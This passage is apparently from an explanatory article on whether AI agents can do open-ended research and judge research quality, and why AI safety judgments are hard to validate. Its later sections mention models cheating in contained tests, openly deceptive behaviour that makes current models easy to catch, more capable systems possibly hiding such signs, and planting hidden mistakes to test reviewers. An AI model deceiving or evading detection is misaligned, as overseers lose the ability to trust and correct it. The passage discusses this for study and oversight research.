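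The agents had technical skill and sensible ideas. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Both reviewers said the agents' starting hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave them up when the first results were negative. Since they started with their most ambitious idea, they ended up with their weakest. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. Both agents finished with more than half their model credit unspent.

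The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the flaws that the authors later criticised. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of trying a different approach. They had trouble setting priorities because the reviews listed the most serious flaws alongside many minor ones. One more lenient outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its reviews too much weight.

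If AI reviewers can recognise bad research better than agents can avoid it, developers could use the reviewers' verdicts as a training reward. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but point out that both papers deserved rejection. A reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. To find out whether the AI reviewer can tell good research from bad, someone would have to give it some strong papers too, ideally on the same questions.

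Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Bias is unlikely to explain the whole result, since both papers broke the conference's page limit and would have failed before getting a full review. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, showed nearly all the same weaknesses. Stronger models have appeared since then, so the result is better evidence of where agents go wrong than of what the best current agent can do.

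The logs also provide some evidence against the worry about hidden errors. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their data or hidden experiments to make their results look better. The agents even dropped claims that would have been easier to promote. Their main mistake was to treat a few failed tests as proof that an approach couldn't work. Experts who knew the question well saw this quickly, but reviewers who knew it less well might have missed it.

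If judgment of this kind improves slowly, it will limit the benefit of faster experiments. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, makes this point with Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest part of a process limits its overall speed. If AI makes half the work in a project 100 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the project still takes 50.5% of the original time. The essay predicts rapid progress on work with verifiable results but not a general explosion in AI progress. Its authors acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in this debate, and they recruited collaborators who didn't all share it.

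### Better designs than questions

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) looked separately at how well models design political science studies and how well they choose questions. Their benchmark, SnyderBench, is named after Jim Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics and Hall's former adviser. They showed 19 models summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers, then had each model write 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics. AI graders and human graders, who were PhD candidates in the field, then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which were which.

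The graders chose which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which study would teach more about something important if nobody knew the answers yet. GPT-4's designs won only 9% of the time, but almost all the leading models released in 2026 beat Snyder's papers on design. Older models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, although such states usually differ in other ways. The newer models looked for natural experiments, in which an outside event affects one group and not another, much as random assignment would.

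Most models did worse than Snyder's papers at choosing questions. 杨 (2026) reports in *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*, on the Chinese news site DoNews, that GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of the comparisons on design, but that no OpenAI model won more than half on the choice of question. Only Claude Fable 5.1 was clearly better than Snyder's papers at choosing questions.

Nobody carried out any of the proposals, so the design scores are also opinions, and they don't establish that models have learned the checkable half of research but not the uncheckable half. A published study has to work with real data, while a proposal can rely on a natural experiment that turns out to be unusable. When Si and colleagues had researchers carry out AI-written ideas, the ideas lost their early advantage, and the same could happen to these designs.

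The question scores are even harder to interpret because the human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that quality may not be a meaningful target here, or that people may value a question partly because a person asked it. Purely random grading would put every model near 50%, so the repeated losses suggest that the graders as a whole preferred something about Snyder's questions. They may have recognised that the questions were important, or just recognised the kind of question that political scientists are used to. The standard was also very high, because the models' ordinary proposals were competing with some of the most successful papers by one of the field's top scholars.

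Zhong and colleagues found almost the reverse of the SnyderBench result, with agents often taking up the same problems as computer scientists but rarely their concrete approaches. Both results can be true, because an approach can differ from what researchers do next and still impress graders. In *rTaste* (2026), agents read a new paper, proposed five small, inexpensive experiments, predicted the results and chose among their own proposals. A team of agents did not, on average, propose measurably better experiments than a single agent. Agents were worse at judging the proposals than at writing them, so good proposals are weak evidence that a model can tell which proposals are good.

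### When the outcome is too dangerous to wait for

Most of the unanswered questions so far would eventually get an outcome if someone ran the study and waited, but for some safety judgments, waiting for the outcome is dangerous. Suppose a judge must decide whether a new AI system would cause serious harm if a company released it. If the company withholds the system, there is no outcome to learn from. If the company releases it and nothing happens, the system may be safe, or it may not yet have had a good opportunity to cause harm. The clearest label is the harm itself, which comes too late for a better judgment to prevent it.

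A laboratory can run a random sample of rejected proposals, but it can't reasonably release a random sample of the AI systems its judge considers dangerous. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this removes the usual way science corrects bad judgment. Physicists could abandon the aether after an experiment went against it, and the delay did no harm. But a laboratory that relies on an overconfident safety assessment could deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error. If that system also does safety research, it may then help assess its successor.

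A good record so far offers only limited reassurance. If a company has released 20 systems without a catastrophe, each could have had an independent 14% chance of causing one, and there would still have been about a 5% chance of 20 safe releases in a row (0.86 to the 20th power). The record alone therefore isn't enough to confidently rule out a risk that high. The earlier systems were also weaker than the next one, so its risk could be higher than any of theirs.

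Developers can still learn from less serious outcomes, such as cheating in a contained test or misbehaviour by a weaker model. Bowkis and colleagues note that current models are often easy to catch because they state their intentions in their reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. A judge trained on these cases may learn to look for signs that a more capable system wouldn't show. Athey and colleagues require early signs of a long-term outcome to mean the same thing in new cases as in old ones. The same condition applies here, but nobody can safely collect the outcomes that would confirm it is met.

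### Two ways to test transfer safely

Researchers can still study transfer on tasks that resemble the dangerous ones but have answers someone can check. Bowkis and colleagues propose two sources of such tasks. One is work that experts can grade but non-experts can't. A developer could train a judge using only checkable tasks and non-experts' opinions, then have experts grade its verdicts. The non-experts stand in for people supervising an AI system more capable than themselves. If the judge learns to repeat the non-experts' mistakes, the experts can catch them.

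Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team prompt an AI agent to hide mistakes in a collection of papers while another team looks for them with AI help. Because the first team knows where the mistakes are, it can count how many the second team misses and see which kinds are hardest to find. Planted mistakes may differ from those that AI agents make by accident, so finding the planted ones would not show that reviewers can also find the accidental ones.

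The other source is finished research from after a model's knowledge cutoff. Researchers could give an agent the notes, meeting records and code from the first part of a project, have it decide what to do next, and compare its decisions with what the project later found. They could also train copies of the same model on different proxies, such as experimental results or citation counts, and see which proxy improves those decisions most. Older models would be useful even though they are weaker, because more research has appeared since their cutoffs. A model whose training data end in mid-2024 could now be tested on more than two years of results.

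Finished research is an imperfect test because records written with hindsight can reveal the answer, and failed projects are less likely to leave good records. Expert grading has a more basic limit, because it can only show transfer to tasks that experts judge well. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about tasks that experts also get wrong.

The closest available substitute is a set of questions that experts once got wrong and later evidence settled. A small example is the set of difficult idea pairs that many of Wen and colleagues' expert panels judged wrongly. The researchers' trained system did better than the panels on these pairs, but it had trained on the same kind of outcome, so its result doesn't test transfer. To test transfer, researchers would have to train a judge on other kinds of outcomes and hold out every pair of this kind for the test.
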